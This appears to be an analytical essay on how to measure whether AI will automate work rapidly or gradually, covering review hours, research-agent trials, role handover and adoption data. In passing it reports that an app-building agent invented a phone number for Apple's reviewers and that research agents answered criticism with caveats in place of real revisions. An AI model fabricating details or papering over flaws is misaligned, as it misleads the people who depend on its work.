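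Clients reject some human work too, so the panel should compare the AI's pass rate with the freelancers' acceptance rate rather than with 100%. If clients accept 80% of what freelancers first deliver, an AI that passes 60% is 20 points behind them. The panel should also ignore small changes in the AI's score, because with 240 projects and a true pass rate of 50%, chance alone would put most scores between 44% and 56%.

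The test's main weakness is its choice of projects. Work that a client can describe in a brief and send to a stranger is the easiest kind to separate from the rest of a business. A score of 90% would show that AI can do commissioned projects, but it wouldn't show whether AI can do work that depends on a firm's unwritten knowledge. Clients may also accept work whose faults appear only later, so the panel should ask them again after six months.

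### Human hours for each accepted result

OpenAI's researchers measured part of this in *GDPval* (2025). Experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to assess an AI's version of it, which is longer than the hour or so that Mollick reported. The earlier formula for the cost of delegating, in which a person reviews everything and redoes whatever fails, then gives these totals:

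| Share of AI's work accepted | Human minutes per task | Share of that time spent on review |
|---|---|---|
| 39% (GPT-5) | 355 | 31% |
| 83% (GPT-5.4, counting ties) | 178 | 61% |
| 100% | 109 | 100% |

Only the GPT-5 row follows the paper's calculation. The other rows depend on two assumptions, that better work takes just as long to review and that a client would accept any work the judges rated as good as a person's. Even so, the table shows why review time distinguishes the two views better than quality scores do. Going from 83% to perfect work would save 69 minutes per task, and any further saving would have to come from reviewing the work faster or not reviewing it.

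Review time may fall slowly even while AI improves quickly. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who keeps checking until another minute is no longer worth the errors it would catch. In one example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and causes ten hours of damage if it gets through. The best checking time is then about 20 minutes when half of the drafts contain an error and 9 minutes when one in twenty does, so a tenfold drop in errors roughly halves the checking time. Below an error rate of about 0.85%, checking is no longer worthwhile. If real reviewers behave like this, their hours could look consistent with the gradual view until shortly before they stop checking.

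People may also check less because they trust AI too much. Lijo describes two analysts who receive the same AI draft with two wrong figures. One finds and corrects them in 34 minutes, while the other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. Measuring only time would make the second analyst look better. Lijo also ran an experiment with an AI reviewer instead of a person. When he told it the true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When he told it that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs.

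A sound study would report both the hours spent and the errors that got past the reviewer. Workers would record all the time they spent briefing, answering questions, checking and repairing, and auditors would later examine a sample of accepted work without knowing whether AI had helped. If AI saves 18 minutes per task but three more errors per hundred tasks get past the reviewer, it is worth using only if fixing an error takes less than 600 minutes (18 divided by 0.03). The audit sample would need to be large. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of results contain an error, auditors would have to check about 300 results and find no errors.

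It is easy to leave out the time spent briefing an agent when counting the human work involved. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and submit it to Apple's App Store. The agent took 45 minutes and needed one avoidable intervention, when it could not find the login details it had been given. It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers, which the team discovered only later. Before the agent started, the team had spent about eight hours setting up the agent and its accounts. Spread over a thousand apps, that set-up time would be small, but for one app it was most of the human work.

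Most firms have no such records. *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026) defines the burden of overseeing AI in software as the effort to review, validate, repair and integrate its output, which excludes the effort of briefing the AI. *ACEM* (2026), a cost model for software agents, includes review and rework but assigns no cost to planning. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) found no data on how long developers spend monitoring agents or solving the problems that agents pass back to them, so its simulation assumes 2.5 hours of monitoring a week.

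### Work that takes months to judge

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a promising design. The researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, which the papers' original authors had worked on for months. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use and separate credit for computing. The original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission. The agents could not look up the answers, and the graders knew the questions unusually well.

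Both agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders clearly rejected both papers, giving them overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research, and they finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. A second run of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways. *Beyond Final Scores*, another evaluation of research agents from August 2026, likewise found that agents did not consistently repeat their best work and seldom produced real innovations.

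These results slightly favour the gradual view. If an agent fails in two independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 78% by the usual 95% standard. The low marks are more informative than the number of rejections, because they show that neither paper came close to acceptance. However, the graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kapoor and Narayanan, who were on the team, are the best-known advocates of the gradual view. Either result would be harder to dismiss if the *AI 2027* forecasters helped choose the next set of questions.

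A larger version might recruit 50 research groups and companies at the start of their projects. Each would seal its question and plan, and an agent would work on the same question for the same number of months. Outside experts would then compare the results without knowing which came from AI. Where possible, they would also wait for the outcome, such as whether a finding held up or a product sold.

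A model tested on a six-month project would be outdated by the time the results were published. If task-length horizons double every 3.6 months, they would more than triple during the project, before anyone had graded the work. A failure would therefore be weak evidence about the models on sale at publication, but a success would be much stronger evidence, since later models would presumably do at least as well.

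### Handing over a whole role

Job losses alone do not show that AI has taken over a role. A firm may cut staff because sales are falling, or let quality drop, or move the work to people it doesn't count as doing that job. Suppose an insurer closes a claims team of 20 people who together worked 800 hours a week, and announces that AI now does their job. It also hires five contractors to review difficult claims for a combined 200 hours a week, and 100 branch employees each spend two extra hours a week on complaints. Human work on claims has fallen by half, but the role has not disappeared.

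To measure this properly, researchers would have to track the work rather than the job title. An insurer with 40 branches could hand claims to AI in 20 of them, chosen at random, and wait a year before doing so in the rest. Researchers would compare the two groups on claims settled, errors found in audits, complaints, and all the human hours spent on claims, including those of contractors and managers. If the rapid view is right, hours will fall close to zero in the branches using AI while output and quality hold steady. If the gradual view is right, firms will either keep a substantial number of people on the work or accept worse results.

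This test can also miss automation. Firms built around AI may never create the role, so a study of existing insurers would leave them out even if they took over the market. Researchers would need to compare human hours per claim across the whole industry, including new firms.

### The delay between a capability and its use

The gradual view depends most on the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists, which AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes. A direct test would record two dates for each of many tasks: when AI first did the task to a professional standard on unpublished work, and when, say, a quarter of the firms that do the task had AI doing most of it. If the gap between the two dates keeps shrinking, that would support the rapid view.

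Comparing average delays can mislead, because recent capabilities that spread slowly have not finished spreading and are left out of the average. Suppose AI gained ten capabilities in 2014 and ten more in 2024, and the capabilities in each group took one, two, three and up to ten years to spread. By the end of 2027, researchers could see all ten delays from 2014, which average 5.5 years, but only the three shortest from 2024, which average two. Diffusion would seem much faster for the 2024 group, although its pace had not changed. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing the share of each group that spread within three years, which is three in ten for both.

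How fast AI appears to spread also depends on what counts as use. People can buy a chatbot subscription in minutes, so counting subscriptions would make almost any AI capability appear to spread faster than electricity did. A useful measure has to show how much of the task AI does.

### Indicators on offer, and who holds the data

Tawil proposes that analysts follow three groups of measures. The first covers what AI can do and how reliably, and includes the Remote Labor Index and CRUX, the project behind the app and research-paper experiments. The second covers adoption by the firms that move first, such as their spending on AI. The third is meant to show whether AI is helping workers or replacing them, and includes wages, output and job advertisements in affected occupations. The list is sensible, but many of its measures would rise under either view. Tawil also asks researchers to agree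 on thresholds that would trigger stronger policies, which would make the list more like a test.

The survey by Karger and colleagues gives dated, numerical forecasts, but those for 2030 overlap too much to separate the two views soon. When the researchers pooled the economists' forecasts of average growth for 2025 to 2029, the middle 80% ran from 0.7 to 4.6% a year overall, and from 1.2 to 6.4% assuming rapid AI progress. If both ranges follow a bell curve, average growth of 4%, about the rate of the post-war boom, would be only 1.1 times as likely with rapid progress as in the overall forecast, and growth of 5% about twice as likely. The forecasts for labour force participation overlap similarly, and those for the share of white-collar jobs barely differ by 2030.

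More detailed data exist, but different organisations hold different parts:

| Test | What exists | What is missing | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New projects | Remote Labor Index | Regular rounds of unpublished work, with freelancers' acceptance rates | Clients and freelance marketplaces |
| Human hours | Review times from GDPval | Time spent on briefing, monitoring and repair, and errors found later | Employers, and AI companies with records of users' instructions and corrections |
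| Months-long work | A few case studies | Dozens of projects with judges who don't know which work is AI's | Research groups and companies |
| Whole roles | Payroll records | The same records linked to AI use, output and quality | Payroll companies, AI companies and employers |
| Delay before wide use | Surveys, spending data and AI companies' usage reports | Dated capabilities, and the share of each task that AI does | The US Census Bureau and AI companies |

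ADP has monthly payroll records on more than 26 million US workers, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab uses a sample of them to update its employment figures every month. These records show who has a job, but not what AI does at their workplace. AI companies can see what people ask their models to do, but not whether an employer used the result or hired fewer people afterwards. The Census Bureau regularly surveys firms on whether they use AI, but a firm that answers yes may have automated a department or bought one subscription.

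Tawil supports a proposal for the US Department of Labor to work with AI developers and with payroll and hiring platforms to publish more detailed data. The data would help most with the test of whole roles. They would do little to measure the human hours behind each accepted result, because neither payroll records nor AI companies' logs show how long a person spent reading a draft before deciding to trust it. Employers would have to measure that themselves, and those that have done so have little reason to publish results that might help a competitor or embarrass the firm.
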